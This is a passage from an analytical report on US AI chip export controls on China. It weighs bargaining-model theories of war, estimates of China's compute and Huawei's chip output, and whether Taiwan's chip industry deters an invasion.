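| Starting point | 0.5 | 30 | 20 |
| China has less trade to lose | 0.5 | 10 | 40 |
| China's military is weaker | 0.4 | 30 | 10 |
| Both | 0.4 | 10 | 30 |

If the cost of war falls to 10, China needs 40, and the 30 it gets from the status quo is no longer enough. If the controls instead lower its chance of winning to 0.4, it needs only 10 and has even less reason to fight than before. If both things happen, China needs exactly the 30 it already has. Whether the controls raise or lower the risk of war therefore depends on which change is larger, and that can't be determined from the theory. The evidence on whether losing Taiwan's chips would restrain Beijing is relevant to the cost of war.

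*Power and Resilience* (Kooi 2024) applies the same reasoning to trade disputes and cyberattacks as well as wars. A country that would lose less in a conflict will concede less to avoid one. In Kooi's model, a government can weaken an adversary's bargaining position by making trade easier in peacetime and harder in a conflict, so that the adversary has more to lose. A peacetime export ban imposes part of that loss in advance, which leaves the government with less to threaten.

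A dissatisfied China would not necessarily go to war. In the second row of the table, the United States could raise China's share from 30 to just over 40. It would keep almost 60, far more than the 20 it could expect from fighting. Powell shows that in this simple version of the model, a satisfied state that knows how much its rival needs always prefers to concede that much. If war would do a state less damage, it therefore demands more, but fighting breaks out only if something prevents a deal.

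Secrecy is one such obstacle. Each government knows things about its own strength and resolve that the other does not, and each has a reason to exaggerate. The United States might mistake a real demand for a bluff and offer too little. Fearon gives the example of the Russo-Japanese War of 1904, which Russian leaders were almost certain they would win, while Japan's chief of staff put the odds at even. Japan could not correct the Russians, because they would not have believed a mere claim of strength, and revealing its plans would have made those plans less likely to work. Chip controls could create similar misunderstandings if Washington overestimates how much they have weakened China.

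### When power is about to shift

The other obstacle is that neither government can bind itself to keep a promise. This matters most when one side expects to become weaker. Suppose the prize in the example is worth 100 now and 300 later, and China's chance of winning a war drops from 0.5 to 0.1 in between because the United States pulls far ahead in AI. The winner of a war now would keep the prize for both periods, so war now is worth 0.5 × 400 − 30 = 170 to China.

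Under peace, China can get at most the whole 100 now. Later, war would be worth 0.1 × 300 − 30 = 0 to China, so the United States would not need to offer it anything. Peace is therefore worth at most 100 to China, which is less than war now is worth, so China attacks. This is a preventive war, which a state starts because it expects to be weaker later. It can happen even if China does not fear an American attack. Fearon stresses that a declining state goes to war because of the peace terms it would have to accept later.

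The United States could instead give China 100 now and promise it another 100 later, which would leave each side with 200 rather than the 170 it could expect from war. But once the United States had grown stronger, it would have a strong incentive to break the promise, and no court could stop it. Fearon and Powell call this a commitment problem.

The result holds even if the United States demands less than it could. It could expect 0.9 × 300 − 30 = 240 from a later war and would not accept less in peace, so it could credibly promise China at most 60 later. Peace would then be worth at most 160 to China, which is still less than 170.

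The result does depend on how much power shifts. If China's chance of winning fell only to 0.4, a later war would still be worth 90 to it. Peace could then be worth as much as 190, and China would have no reason to attack. In Powell's version of the model, with states that care about the future almost as much as the present, the declining state fights if

drop in its chance of winning × (1 − share of the prize that war destroys) > share of the prize that war destroys.

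If war destroys a fifth of the prize, the drop must be more than 25 percentage points, and it must come quickly. Whether AI could shift military power that much is a separate question. If China's losses from war exceeded 100 in the example, it would choose peace even if its chance of winning were about to collapse. A control that weakened China and also reduced its losses from war would therefore be more dangerous than one that only weakened it.

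Fearon notes that a rising state can sometimes avoid an attack by giving up part of its new strength. Selling a rival some chips but not the best ones might also prevent an attack if it kept the gap between the two states from growing too fast.

The same reasoning can also favor the controls. If China would otherwise overtake the United States, the United States is the declining power and has the motive for a preventive war. Controls that kept the balance steady would remove that motive. Liu and Wen (2021), in *Inefficient Peace or Preventive War?*, describe another way trade barriers might keep the peace. In their model, a barrier shrinks the market the two states are competing for, so the declining state gains less by fighting over it. The model is mainly about trade wars, although they say it can also describe military ones. Their argument applies only loosely to the chip controls, because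 the barrier in their model is one the rising state chooses to keep, whereas the controls are American restrictions on a rising China.

Among other simplifications, the bargaining model treats each country as a single calculating person and gives Taiwan no say in its own future. Erik Gartzke objected in *War Is in the Error Term* (1999) that Fearon's conditions are necessary for war but not sufficient, and that whether a dispute ends in war depends partly on chance. The model can show what raises or lowers the risk of war, but it cannot predict a war.

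### An early version of the question

Within days of the first rules, people concerned about AI risk noticed that the controls might raise risks as well as lower them. Stephen Clare (2022) asked how the rules would affect the risk of global catastrophe in *The US expands restrictions on AI exports to China*, posted on the Effective Altruism Forum on October 14, 2022. He thought it plausible that separating the US and Chinese economies in critical sectors would make conflict more likely, because each side would then lose less from a broken supply chain. But he described the evidence that trade promotes peace as "surprisingly mixed".

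On the other hand, Clare suggested that the controls might lower the risk if the moment when one power overtakes another is especially dangerous and the controls would delay that moment for China and the United States. He did not know which effect was larger. He added that even if the controls made war more likely, their effect on the total risk of an existential catastrophe would remain unclear, because they also affect who develops AI and how fast.

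The replies were just as divided. The commenter aogara expected the rules to slow Chinese AI by a few years but thought they "definitely" raised the chance of war. He also worried that the United States would lose its ability to use chips as leverage for safety standards, which he thought would matter more if advanced AI was still a long way off. Geoffrey Miller, who had taught online classes for a Chinese university, thought Beijing would take the rules as a sign that it was in an AI arms race and would be encouraged to invest more. Wei Dai was impressed by how carefully officials seemed to have targeted Chinese AI and chips while sparing the wider economy.

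## Whether the controls slow China's AI or speed its independence

Most arguments that the export controls raise the risk of war begin with a claim about the chip industry. When Washington bars Chinese companies from buying American chips, it removes foreign competitors from the Chinese market and gives customers there a reason to help Chinese chipmakers improve. Critics say that China then replaces its American suppliers sooner than it otherwise would have, and that the United States loses both its lead in AI and the leverage it had while China needed its chips.

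The United States could lose its leverage over China and still keep its lead, because China could stop depending on American chips by making do with worse ones. By late 2026 China was moving roughly in that direction, though it still relied heavily on foreign chips and parts.

### The case that the controls backfire

The Information Technology and Innovation Foundation, a Washington think tank, makes the claim most bluntly. Its spring 2025 paper, *Overly Stringent Export Controls Chip Away at American AI Leadership*, calls the chip controls largely a failure and says they are "hastening" China's rise. Its main example is Huawei, China's leading designer of AI chips. TSMC made Huawei's Ascend 910 in 2019. After the United States restricted Huawei, the company moved production to mainland China and had an improved version, the 910B, by 2022. Analysts expected its successor, the 910C, to match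 Nvidia's H100 at 60 to 70 percent of the cost.

The 910C came fairly close to the H100, but it is a poor example of Chinese independence. Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI hardware, cites a teardown that found TSMC processors and South Korean memory inside it. Huawei had stockpiled and smuggled large amounts of both.

Steinfeld argues that the controls changed Chinese companies' motives. Many of these companies used to prefer foreign suppliers, whatever Beijing wanted. The controls forced them to buy from Chinese suppliers, so private companies and the state now want the same thing. Huawei, for example, has had to turn to local suppliers that could never have competed with American ones, and it now provides them with money and the demands of a difficult customer.

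Steinfeld also warns that American chip companies could enter a "death spiral." They spend an average of almost 19 percent of their revenue on research. If they lose Chinese sales, they may cut research, fall behind and lose more sales, as the telecom equipment makers Lucent and Nortel did after the dot-com crash. This has not happened to Nvidia so far. Its revenue more than doubled to $115.84 billion in the quarter it reported in November 2026, according to The Straits Times' *Nvidia delivers strong results as investors weigh post-Huang future* (2026). The company forecast $130 billion for the next quarter while assuming no data-center chip sales to China. A chipmaker without booming AI demand to replace its Chinese sales might do worse.

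The best-known critic is Jensen Huang, who led Nvidia for three decades and resigned as chief executive in November 2026. ITIF quotes him as saying of China in 2025, "We're very, very close." Huang pushed for more exports to China, which Nvidia had obvious commercial reasons to want. When the government restricted the H20 chip in April 2025, the company expected a $5.5 billion charge. Huang's argument may still be right, but his estimates of Chinese progress need checking against those of people without a financial stake.

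*AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026), from the London think tank Chatham House, argues that hardware controls will largely fail to hold China back because smugglers get around them and developers learn to do more with less compute. It proposes adding other layers of control, such as checks on who uses powerful models through the cloud. Critics sometimes cite Chatham House to support the claim that the controls have sped up China's chip industry, but the paper makes a different argument that doesn't depend on that claim.

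### What China wanted before the controls

Supporters reply that Beijing had already decided to replace foreign chips. According to an analysis from the New York-based Asia Society, the effort dates to 2014, and China has since spent hundreds of billions of dollars on it, wasting billions. On this view, the controls did not create China's ambition but did force Chinese companies to use inferior products at a critical time for the AI industry. Paul Triolo, also of the Asia Society, disagrees with the policy and wants to lift many of the controls.

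State funding supports part of this reply. ITIF lists national chip funds of 139 billion yuan in 2014, 204 billion in 2019 and 344 billion in 2024. The first predates any serious American attempt to restrict Chinese chipmaking. The later funds were larger, but nobody can say how much of the growth is due to the controls.

US controls also began before October 2022, which supporters overlook when they stress that China was already seeking independence by then. American restrictions nearly bankrupted the Chinese telecom company ZTE before Xi Jinping personally asked President Trump to lift them. Washington restricted Huawei in 2019 and SMIC, China's largest foundry, in 2020. Steinfeld thinks the ZTE case taught Chinese officials to expect more restrictions, and by 2020 Xi was calling for breakthroughs in "stranglehold" technologies.

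State money alone had not achieved much. In 2020 about 22,000 Chinese firms, including some in online gambling and seafood, registered as chip companies to qualify for subsidies. A large company that must buy from Chinese chip suppliers may help them more than another subsidy would. The critics' claim that the controls speed China's independence is therefore more convincing about companies than about the government, which would have pursued independence anyway.

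### China's share of the world's AI compute

Researchers usually count compute in "H100-equivalents". They divide the number of 8-bit operations a chip can perform per second by the H100's figure, so a chip half as fast counts as 0.5. The measure leaves out memory and software, so it underrates chips such as the H20, which is arguably better than an H100 at running trained models.

Estimates of China's share range from about 5 to 14 percent, mostly because they count different things:

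- Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Owners explorer* counts chips by owner. Chinese companies owned just over 5 percent of the compute in leading AI chips at the end of 2025, leaving out smuggled chips, and their share had been falling.
- Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* counts chips by location, using customs records and data on Chinese production. Since 2022, about 10 percent of AI compute has ended up in China and 72 percent in the United States.
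- ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?*, from spring 2026, also counts chips that Chinese companies rent abroad. It arrives at 2.8 million H100-equivalents out of about 20 million worldwide, or 14 percent.

ChinaTalk, a newsletter on Chinese technology, built its estimate from four sources of supply. A colleague separately estimated how much compute China's AI models would need and reached almost the same total.

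| Source of China's compute | H100-equivalents | Range |
|---|---|---|
| Foreign chips bought legally | 460,000 | 395,000 to 570,000 |
| Smuggled chips | 452,000 | 193,500 to 1,345,000 |
| Chinese-designed chips | 904,000 | 560,000 to 1,100,000 |
| Chips rented abroad | 1,026,000 | 600,000 to 1,800,000 |

About two-thirds of the compute available to Chinese companies therefore came from foreign-designed chips. China still depended on these chips, but its companies used them largely through channels that Washington had either forbidden or not yet closed. The November 2026 rule on remote access targets the largest of these channels.

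Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) gives a median estimate of 660,000 H100-equivalents smuggled into China by the end of 2025, or about a third of the compute there, with a 90 percent range from 290,000 to 1.6 million. It combines two methods. One adds up the chips that prosecutors and journalists say went missing on the way to legitimate buyers, almost 300,000 H100-equivalents, and adjusts for false allegations and undetected cases. The other multiplies the number of dealers in China's gray market by the amount each seems to sell. The result depends heavily on a guess that investigators detect about a quarter of all smuggling.

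Trade statistics provide a rough check. China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of such exports to China. Epoch AI considers the gap consistent with about $3 billion of smuggled chips.

### What Chinese factories can make

Huawei's output is growing quickly but remains far below Nvidia's. Epoch AI estimates that Huawei made 800,000 AI chips in 2025 and will make 1.5 million in 2026. The 2026 chips equal about 880,000 H100s in computing power, nearly as much as ChinaTalk counted for all Chinese-designed chips to date. Nvidia will produce about 5.9 million much faster chips, equivalent to about 23 million H100s. Huawei's total is less than 4 percent of that, and at most 6 percent at the extremes of Epoch AI's ranges.

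China may fall further behind in total compute even as it becomes more self-reliant each year. The Council on Foreign Relations' *China's AI Chip Deficit* assumes that Huawei makes 4 million chips in 2027, which it calls very aggressive, and still puts the company's output at only 2 percent of Nvidia's. Both sides of the debate can therefore point to real trends.

The individual chips are also weaker. Huawei's flagship for 2026, the Ascend 950, performs about half as many 8-bit operations per second as Nvidia's H100, which began shipping in 2022. By that measure it is also slower than Huawei's older 910C, which ChinaTalk's figures put at about three-quarters of an H100. Epoch AI suggests this is because the 950 relies much more on SMIC and uses two pieces of silicon of about 400 square millimeters each, while the 910C uses two of about 665, many of them reportedly made by TSMC. A larger piece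 of silicon is more likely to contain a defect, so a factory with many defects has to make its chips smaller. The 950 makes up some of the difference by working on 4-bit numbers, which it handles twice as fast as 8-bit ones.

Manufacturing problems hold back Chinese chip production. Without extreme ultraviolet lithography, SMIC fits about 113 million transistors on a square millimeter, compared with 224 million for the TSMC process used for Nvidia's newest chips. The Asia Society cites estimates that SMIC's most advanced process costs 40 to 50 percent more than TSMC's equivalent and yields about a third as many working chips.

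The tighter bottleneck at present is high-bandwidth memory. Epoch AI worked out where Huawei could get the memory for its 1.5 million chips in 2026:

| Chips | Memory |
|---|---|
| 750,000 | Slower memory that a Chinese company can supply |
| 430,000 | High-bandwidth memory from foreign stockpiles and earlier smuggling |
| 240,000 | Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory |
| 80,000 | Newly smuggled high-bandwidth memory |

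Only about one chip in six will contain Chinese-made high-bandwidth memory, and Epoch AI expects the stockpile to run out this year. If Huawei then had to rely only on Chinese suppliers, its output could stay at around 1 percent of Nvidia's through 2028.

Peddie (2026) reports in *Huawei pulls Ascend roadmap forward again* that in September 2026 Huawei moved the training version of its next chip forward by nine months but admitted that supply could not keep up. Its engineers compensate for weak chips by linking more of them, and they plan systems of 8,192 chips. They also hope to stack layers of circuits, which would allow more transistors without finer printing, but not in AI chips until 2030. Somala and Bye (2026), in *How far behind Nvidia is Huawei?*, took the faster schedule into account and still expect Huawei to remain about four years behind Nvidia until 2030.

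These comparisons may understate how useful Huawei's chips are to its customers in some respects. Epoch AI thinks the 950 may match Nvidia's B300 on memory speed per dollar, which matters for running trained models, even though the B300 is several times as fast at arithmetic. But Epoch AI is guessing at the Huawei chip's price, and Nvidia's software usually makes better use of its hardware than Huawei's does.

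### Who sells AI chips in China

The critics have stronger evidence for their claim that Nvidia has lost the Chinese market. Chinese companies bought about 1.5 million H20s, worth almost $18 billion, before April 2025. In November 2026 Nvidia's interim chief executive, Colette Kress, said the company would stop shipping licensed Hopper chips, including the H200, to China, according to Caixin's *英伟达停止向中国出售H200芯片 三季度业绩超预期* (2026).

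Huawei has filled much of the gap. Eric Xu, one of its leaders, said in September 2026 that its Ascend chips now outsell Nvidia's in China (ServerNews, *Глава Huawei*, 2026), though the company concedes that Nvidia's share is hard to measure. Huawei expects $12 billion in AI chip revenue in 2026, up from $7.5 billion in 2025 (Tom's Hardware, *Huawei could seize China’s AI chip crown in 2026*). Morgan Stanley forecasts that Chinese suppliers will hold 86 percent of the country's AI chip market by 2030 (Wccftech, *Huawei Is The Biggest Winner In China’s AI Market After NVIDIA Pullout*).

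These are shares of sales inside China, however, and a company can dominate a market that it cannot adequately supply.

Beijing has also limited Nvidia's sales in China. When Washington allowed H20 sales again in July 2025, Beijing restricted imports of the chip. After Washington approved the H200 in principle, Beijing attached conditions meant to protect its own industry, and by February 2026 reviews on both sides had kept any of the chips from shipping. Loosening the controls therefore can't restore China's dependence on American chips unless Beijing lets its companies buy them.

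The economist Noah Smith had predicted part of this in a January 2026 article in Asia Times. He ridiculed the idea that the US could keep China "hooked" on American products after announcing the plan in public, since Chinese leaders would obviously work on replacements anyway. He expected Chinese companies to buy every Chinese chip they could get, and American ones as well. The companies did seem to want both, judging by how much they smuggled and rented, but their government was less willing to let them have both.

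Smith also argues that if the controls really helped China's chip industry, Beijing would welcome them instead of constantly demanding their removal. This argument is less persuasive, because a government can object to the immediate harm from a policy that helps its industry later. When Beijing limited imports of the H20, it gave up compute to protect Chinese chipmakers, so it presumably saw some value in a protected market, at least when the chip being kept out was a weaker one.

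That protection may matter most for software. Developers have written AI programs for Nvidia's CUDA platform for two decades, and Huawei's alternative, CANN, is less mature. Epoch AI's *Why China isn’t about to leap ahead of the West on compute* describes the software for Chinese chips as buggy and poorly documented, and predicts that Chinese developers will prefer Western chips for at least a few years. But software improves when many people have to use it. *Stack battles*, from the Brussels think tank Bruegel, finds that switching has become cheaper, that leading Chinese models now run on Huawei's Ascend chips, and that the protected home market is large enough to support the software while it matures. Almost none of this existed two years earlier. A shortage of chipmaking machines does little to slow software development, so software is probably the best evidence that the controls are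 speeding up China's independence.

### Why good Chinese models do not settle the matter

By late 2026, the best Chinese models were some months behind the best American ones, while Huawei's chips are about four years behind Nvidia's. Critics take the small gap between models as proof that the chip controls have failed. In January 2025 the Chinese company DeepSeek released R1, which rivaled leading American models at a fraction of the reported cost. Brookings' *If superintelligence isn’t imminent, the Trump administration may be right to loosen* (2026) cites a more recent example, GLM-5 from the Chinese company Zhipu, which was similar to American models at coding and relied entirely on Chinese chips.

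Hugging Face's *On the Shifting Global Compute Landscape* puts the cost of R1's additional training at less than $300,000, but this covers only the final stage, which started from a large model DeepSeek had already trained. Chinese developers had legally bought Nvidia chips equivalent to hundreds of thousands of H100s, and had smuggled or rented others. Their models therefore show what China can do with a limited supply of foreign chips, but not what it could have done without the controls.

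More efficient training methods help both countries. Epoch AI's figures by location imply that the United States has seven times as much compute as China. If a new training method halves the compute needed for any given result, each country can do twice as much as before, and the ratio is still seven to one. Chinese companies publish many of their models and methods, so American developers can adopt the improvements and run them on more chips. Efficiency gains help China reach a fixed level of ability, but they don't help it catch up with the United States.

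Compute also limits how many people can use a finished model. Every answer uses chip time, and an AI agent that works for hours uses far more than a short chat. The Asia Society reports that Zhipu limited new sign-ups for its coding product to 20 percent of their earlier daily level because demand overwhelmed its servers. DeepSeek's service has often slowed or failed under heavy use. According to Epoch AI, Huawei's large data center in Inner Mongolia has about 7 percent of the computing capacity of the world's largest, SpaceX's Colossus 2 in Tennessee.

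A chip shortage in China does less to limit the use of models that anyone can download, because users abroad run them on their own hardware. The Asia Society says Chinese models account for almost 30 percent of the worldwide use of such open models. The shortage hurts China more when it wants to sell AI services, run many agents, or equip its economy and armed forces with AI. Its six leading AI companies earn about a tenth as much from AI as OpenAI and Anthropic together, though lower prices and free models presumably explain part of the gap.

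### Has AI progress slowed?

In a February 2026 commentary, Brookings argued that the case for loosening the controls depends on how fast AI advances. If a few more years of growth in compute could produce superintelligence, AI that far surpasses people at every cognitive task, even a short delay for China might give the United States a decisive advantage. But Brookings thought AI had "hit a wall". It saw modest gains on a few tests and models that users could hardly tell apart, and it expected future progress to come mainly from useful applications. If so, delaying China would be worth little, and the controls would shut American companies out of the top end of the world's largest chip market.

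Events since February have gone against that premise. In September 2026, OpenAI published a solution to the Navier–Stokes problem, one of the most famous in mathematics. About 10,000 AI agents had found it in 88 hours, according to Live Science's *Why would you ruin your career?* (September 2026). The evaluation group METR studied how well OpenAI's models predict text they have not seen, a basic measure of what they learn in their main phase of training. In *Interpreting a recent acceleration in pretraining loss* (November 2026), it calculated that their prediction error had fallen about seven times faster since early 2026 than from 2022 through 2025. Known scaling laws would have predicted a slowdown.

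The plateau has not appeared, so by Brookings' own reasoning the case for loosening the controls is weaker than it was in February. Results that take 10,000 agents also suggest that a country with more chips can do more research with the same model. This doesn't establish that superintelligence is near. In *AI researchers debate what we should do next*, which Dwarkesh Patel published in November 2026, the researcher Ege Erdil still gave 2040 as his median estimate for full automation.

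Timing also matters, as ICLE argued. Epoch AI forecasts that China will be short of chips for the rest of the decade, but that forecast is of little use in judging a change that takes until 2040. The experience that Huawei's engineers and customers are gaining now may matter more by then.

Even if progress stalled, the Asia Society's point about serving models would still hold. A country with equally good models but a tenth of the chips can use them far less. Loosening the controls would still involve a trade-off, because it would raise Nvidia's sales but also give more Chinese users, businesses and soldiers access to AI.

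### Selling chips while withholding the machines

People often argue about "the controls" as if they were a single policy, but the rules on chips and the rules on chipmaking equipment work differently. A chip adds to China's compute at once and is outdated within a few years. A lithography machine adds nothing at first, but then it prints chips for many years, and Washington can't easily take it back. Selling one and withholding the other gives four possible policies:

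| Policy | China's compute in the next few years | Position of Chinese chipmakers |
|---|---|---|
| Sell both | Highest | Can expand, but must compete with Nvidia |
| Sell chips, withhold equipment | High | Short of machines and must compete with Nvidia |
| Withhold chips, sell equipment | Low at first, then rising | Can expand in a protected market |
| Withhold both | Lowest | Have a protected market but cannot fill it |

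ITIF supports some export controls, but it prefers to sell China chips and withhold the equipment for making them. It praises the Biden administration for bringing Japan and the Netherlands into the equipment controls, saying it is "much easier to control the fishing rod than the fish". Ben Thompson proposes something similar. If they are right, this approach would leave Chinese chipmakers with fewer customers and fewer machines.

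The Institute for Progress, a Washington think tank that supports tight controls, doubts that chip sales would have this effect. The equipment controls already prevent Huawei from making enough chips to meet demand. If Huawei can sell every chip it makes, Nvidia's return would take few of its customers, and Beijing could reserve others for Huawei, for instance by keeping foreign chips out of critical infrastructure. Huawei's admission that supply is short and Beijing's treatment of the H20 both fit this account. The shortage also weakens the claim that withholding chips has greatly increased Chinese production, since the factories can't make more chips to meet extra demand. Extra demand can still bring Chinese chipmakers higher prices and more practice with their software.

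Selling chips to China also clearly shrinks the American lead in AI compute. The Institute for Progress, in figures that Smith quotes, estimated that American companies would get 21 to 49 times as much newly made AI compute as Chinese ones in 2026 if no AI chips reached China from abroad. Unrestricted sales of the H200 would have cut that advantage to between 1.2 and 6.7 times, depending on Chinese demand and the type of arithmetic compared. The conditions in the January 2026 rule would have kept sales well below the unrestricted level, and Beijing's reluctance reduced them further.

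The equipment controls also have a time limit, because China is developing its own machines. In early 2025, former ASML engineers in Shenzhen completed a prototype extreme ultraviolet machine. According to a report that Smith quotes, it generates extreme ultraviolet light but has not made working chips, partly because China can't yet match the precision of Western optics. The government wants it to produce chips by 2028, while people close to the project consider 2030 more realistic. Epoch AI doesn't expect Chinese machines of this kind to make much difference until after that.

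## Whether dependence on Taiwan's chips deters an invasion

The silicon shield is the idea that the world's need for Taiwan's chips protects the island from attack. Critics of the export controls say that Washington is weakening this protection by making China need those chips less. Their argument has four premises:

1. China needs chips from Taiwan.
2. A war over Taiwan would end the supply.
3. The prospect of that loss helps to deter Beijing.
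4. The controls reduce what China has to lose.

Few people reject any of these arguments outright. Most of the disagreement is about how much China would lose, and how much that loss would matter to a government that considers Taiwan part of China.

### Two versions of the silicon shield

McKinney (2024), in *Coming Full Circle on Semiconductor Deterrence*, traces the idea that Taiwan's chips deter an invasion to a newspaper article Craig Addison published in 2000. Addison compared the chips to Kuwait's oil, a resource so important that the United States would step in to protect it. In this version, China holds back because it expects to face American forces. As China also came to rely on Taiwan's chips, a second version became popular, in which China holds back because a war would cut off its own supply.

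The export controls weaken only the version of the deterrence argument based on China's losses. They don't reduce America's need for Taiwan, and may increase its motive to defend the island. *The U.S.-China AI Race is Changing the Stakes for Taiwan*, from the Council on Foreign Relations, describes American leadership in AI as dependent on Taiwan's supply chain. If that lead rests on having more chips than China, the US needs Taiwan's factories to keep supplying them.

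New factories in the United States do more to weaken the version of the argument that relies on American help. Pham and Scholten (2026) warn in *The Chain of Peace* that the United States would be less willing to defend Taiwan if it could make enough chips at home. This change will probably be slow. Fan (2026), in *Taiwan's global AI role pivotal, US analyst says*, reports that David Feith, a former White House official, told a forum in Taipei in June 2026 that Taiwan's role in the AI supply chain was irreplaceable for the foreseeable future.

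ICLE worries that if the controls end China's dependence on Taiwan's chips while the United States still relies on them, a war would disrupt the American economy more than the Chinese chip supply. *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) similarly argues that an invasion would damage the West's ability to develop and use AI much more than China's. Such an imbalance might tempt China to attack, but it also gives the United States a stronger reason to fight.

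The two versions of the argument also differ in what happens if deterrence fails. If China invades despite fearing a chip shortage, the United States might stay out of the war, but if China invades despite fearing American intervention, the result is a war between two nuclear powers. Goldstein (2026) calls this danger a "silicon trap" in the title of *Don't let Taiwan's silicon shield become a US silicon trap*.

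### How much China still buys

The size of the controls' effect depends on how much China still buys from Taiwan outside the controlled categories. CFR's *Will China's Reliance on Taiwanese Chips Prevent a War?* (2023) reports that China imports over $400 billion worth of chips and makes only about 16 percent of what it needs, although it had aimed for 40 percent by 2020. But the $400 billion covers all foreign suppliers, including South Korean memory makers, and some of those chips leave China inside phones and laptops. China's stake in Taiwan's chips is therefore smaller than that figure, though probably still large.

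AI chips make up a small part of China's chip imports. All the H20s that Chinese companies bought before April 2025 cost less than 5 percent of what China spends on chip imports in a year. That figure understates the effect of the controls, because without them Chinese companies would have bought more and better AI chips. Even so, most of the trade is in other products. The controls' performance thresholds exclude ordinary processors for phones, computers and cars. In 2025, for example, the Chinese company Xiaomi launched a phone with a processor that it designed itself and that TSMC made with a 3-nanometer process.

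China, Taiwan and South Korea together account for about half of the world's exports of finished chips, according to EconPol's *Complexities and Dependencies in the Global Semiconductor Value Chain*. China's own factories already make many of the older types used in cars and appliances. China would have more trouble replacing Taiwan's advanced phone and computer processors, which the export controls mostly don't restrict.

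Money is also an imperfect measure of dependence. A car factory can stop for lack of a one-dollar chip, and a government that sees AI as the key to future power might value AI chips far above their price. The controls have left most of the deterrent to invasion in place if Beijing cares most about jobs and exports, but if it cares most about AI, they have already imposed much of the loss that was supposed to deter it.

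China still has something to lose even in AI, because its companies rely heavily on foreign chips that they rent abroad or smuggle in. A war would presumably end the renting and most of the smuggling, although chips already in China would keep working. The November 2026 rule on remote access and Nvidia's decision to stop shipping the H200 both reduce how much China still has to lose.

### What would happen to the factories

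An invasion would almost certainly stop Taiwan's chip production. Defense Priorities cites a 2021 finding by the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission that sudden shutdowns would damage equipment that could take months or years to repair or replace. Many of TSMC's engineers might also leave or refuse to work for an occupying government.

Even undamaged, fully staffed factories would need foreign supplies. In the Defense Priorities paper, published two days before the October 2022 controls, Christopher McCallion cites an industry study that found at least 50 points in the chip supply chain where production is heavily concentrated in one region, mostly in the United States or allied countries. Those countries could withhold spare parts, chemicals and software. McCallion concludes that Taiwan's factories would be a "hollow prize" and therefore a weak motive for an invasion.

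If captured factories are useless, China gains nothing by taking them, but that does not deter a war it wants for other reasons. The factories can help deter such a war only because China would lose the chips it now receives. Export controls directly affect that loss, but captured factories would be just as useless with or without the controls, at least until China can supply its own machines and materials.

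Beijing might see Taiwan's chip industry as a reason to invade. In June 2022 the prominent Chinese economist Chen Wenling said that China must seize TSMC if the West imposed sanctions like those on Russia. Another commentator, Chen Feng, described the industry as a possible "springboard" for China's economy. Neither speaks for Xi Jinping, but deterrence depends on what Chinese leaders believe about the factories, even if those beliefs are wrong.

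It is harder to judge whether dependence on Taiwan's chips would deter a blockade. Taiwan's factories would run short of imported fuel, but China could decide which ships to let through and might try to keep its own chip orders moving. Taiwan or its suppliers could then refuse to cooperate. Pham and Scholten think chip dependence could also deter a blockade, provided that governments make clear which Chinese actions they would retaliate against and which reversals they would reward. They consider this deterrent most effective against a full invasion.

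### From "Broken Nest" to a remote switch

In 2021 Jared McKinney, now at the US Air Force's Air War College, and Peter Harris suggested that Taiwan threaten to destroy its chipmaking machines if China invaded, so that the loss of its chip production would be certain. Their article, "Broken Nest", appeared in the US Army War College's journal *Parameters*. McKinney says the idea came partly from the Chinese science fiction series that begins with *The Three-Body Problem*, in which people deter an alien invasion by threatening to reveal both worlds' locations to the rest of a hostile universe, which would doom them both.

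The proposal drew strong objections. Michèle Flournoy, a former US under secretary of defense, said that destroying TSMC would cost the world economy $2 trillion in the first year. McKinney replies that an invasion would already have caused enormous damage, and that Flournoy assumes the United States would keep buying chips from an occupied Taiwan. Other critics said there was no need to destroy TSMC's machines because China couldn't run them without ASML's help. McKinney doubts this because Chinese engineers have done surprisingly well with older lithography machines, and he expects them eventually to find a "good enough" way to run the captured ones.

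That is a fair challenge to McCallion's argument, which is strongest for the first few years after an invasion. A Chinese government that planned further ahead might accept several years of idle factories if it expected to get them working eventually.

By 2024 McKinney preferred a "soft kill", in which the chipmaking machines are disabled remotely rather than physically destroyed. Bloomberg had reported in May of that year that ASML could do this to its extreme ultraviolet machines in Taiwan. McKinney argues that a soft kill could disable the machines almost simultaneously and with less risk of an accident, and that the involvement of ASML and the Dutch government makes the threat more credible. His main worry is that the signal might not get through. Before invading, China could cut the fifteen undersea cables that connect Taiwan to the internet, and the satellite service that Taiwan was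 acquiring as a backup was easier to jam than alternatives such as Starlink.

Much as in 2021, McKinney wants China to be sure that it could never use Taiwan's factories. But he also argues that the export controls weaken deterrence, because each chip that Washington withholds in peacetime reduces the shock of losing them all in a war.

McKinney sees a danger in the controls whether or not China develops substitutes for Taiwan's chips. If it does, it will have less to lose from an invasion. If it fails, Beijing might decide that taking Taiwan's chip industry is its only way to get ahead in computing. This second danger exists only if Chinese leaders think they could use the factories, so McKinney believes the controls make it more important to have a credible way to disable the factories.

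### Evidence from past crises

No remote switch has been tested in a real invasion, and the silicon shield has no close precedent, so the best available evidence comes from other kinds of trade. But *How Economic Interdependence Shapes International Security*, from the University of California's Institute on Global Conflict and Cooperation, notes that most studies of trade and conflict use total exports and imports of finished goods. Modern trade increasingly consists of parts that pass through several countries before becoming a final product.

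Pham and Scholten argue that what states trade matters more than how much, because an invader can take some goods by force but not others. Japan seized Indonesia's oil fields in the Second World War because whoever held the wells got the oil. Russia's extensive trade with Europe didn't stop it from invading Ukraine, and it redirected its energy exports after 2022.

Pham and Scholten call a value chain complex when it spreads a good's production across countries, so that making the good depends on foreign inputs a conqueror can't seize. An earlier version of the study, *Complex Global Value Chains and Economic Interdependence* (2023), identifies the key variable as "internationally sourced inputs of traded goods". Advanced chips are an extreme case. TSMC needs ASML's machines, which need lasers from Trumpf and optics from Zeiss, both German companies. It also needs chemicals from Japan, and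 its customers design their chips with mostly American software. Pham and Scholten say China would have more reason to invade if TSMC could make chips entirely from Taiwanese inputs.

The "silicon testudo" is the idea that the whole chip network, not just TSMC, protects Taiwan. It is named after the Roman formation in which soldiers locked their shields together.

*Complex global value chains and economic interdependence* (2026) tests the theory by examining all international crises and whether they escalated. It uses qualitative comparative analysis (QCA), which looks for combinations of conditions that go with an outcome. Ide and Mello reviewed QCA studies from 1987 to 2020 in *QCA in International Relations* and found that peace and conflict was one of the most common subjects.

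In the simplest form of QCA, the researcher records whether each condition was present in each case and then compares the cases. The crises in this table are invented:

| Crisis | Heavy trade | Complex value chain | Outside mediator | Escalated? |
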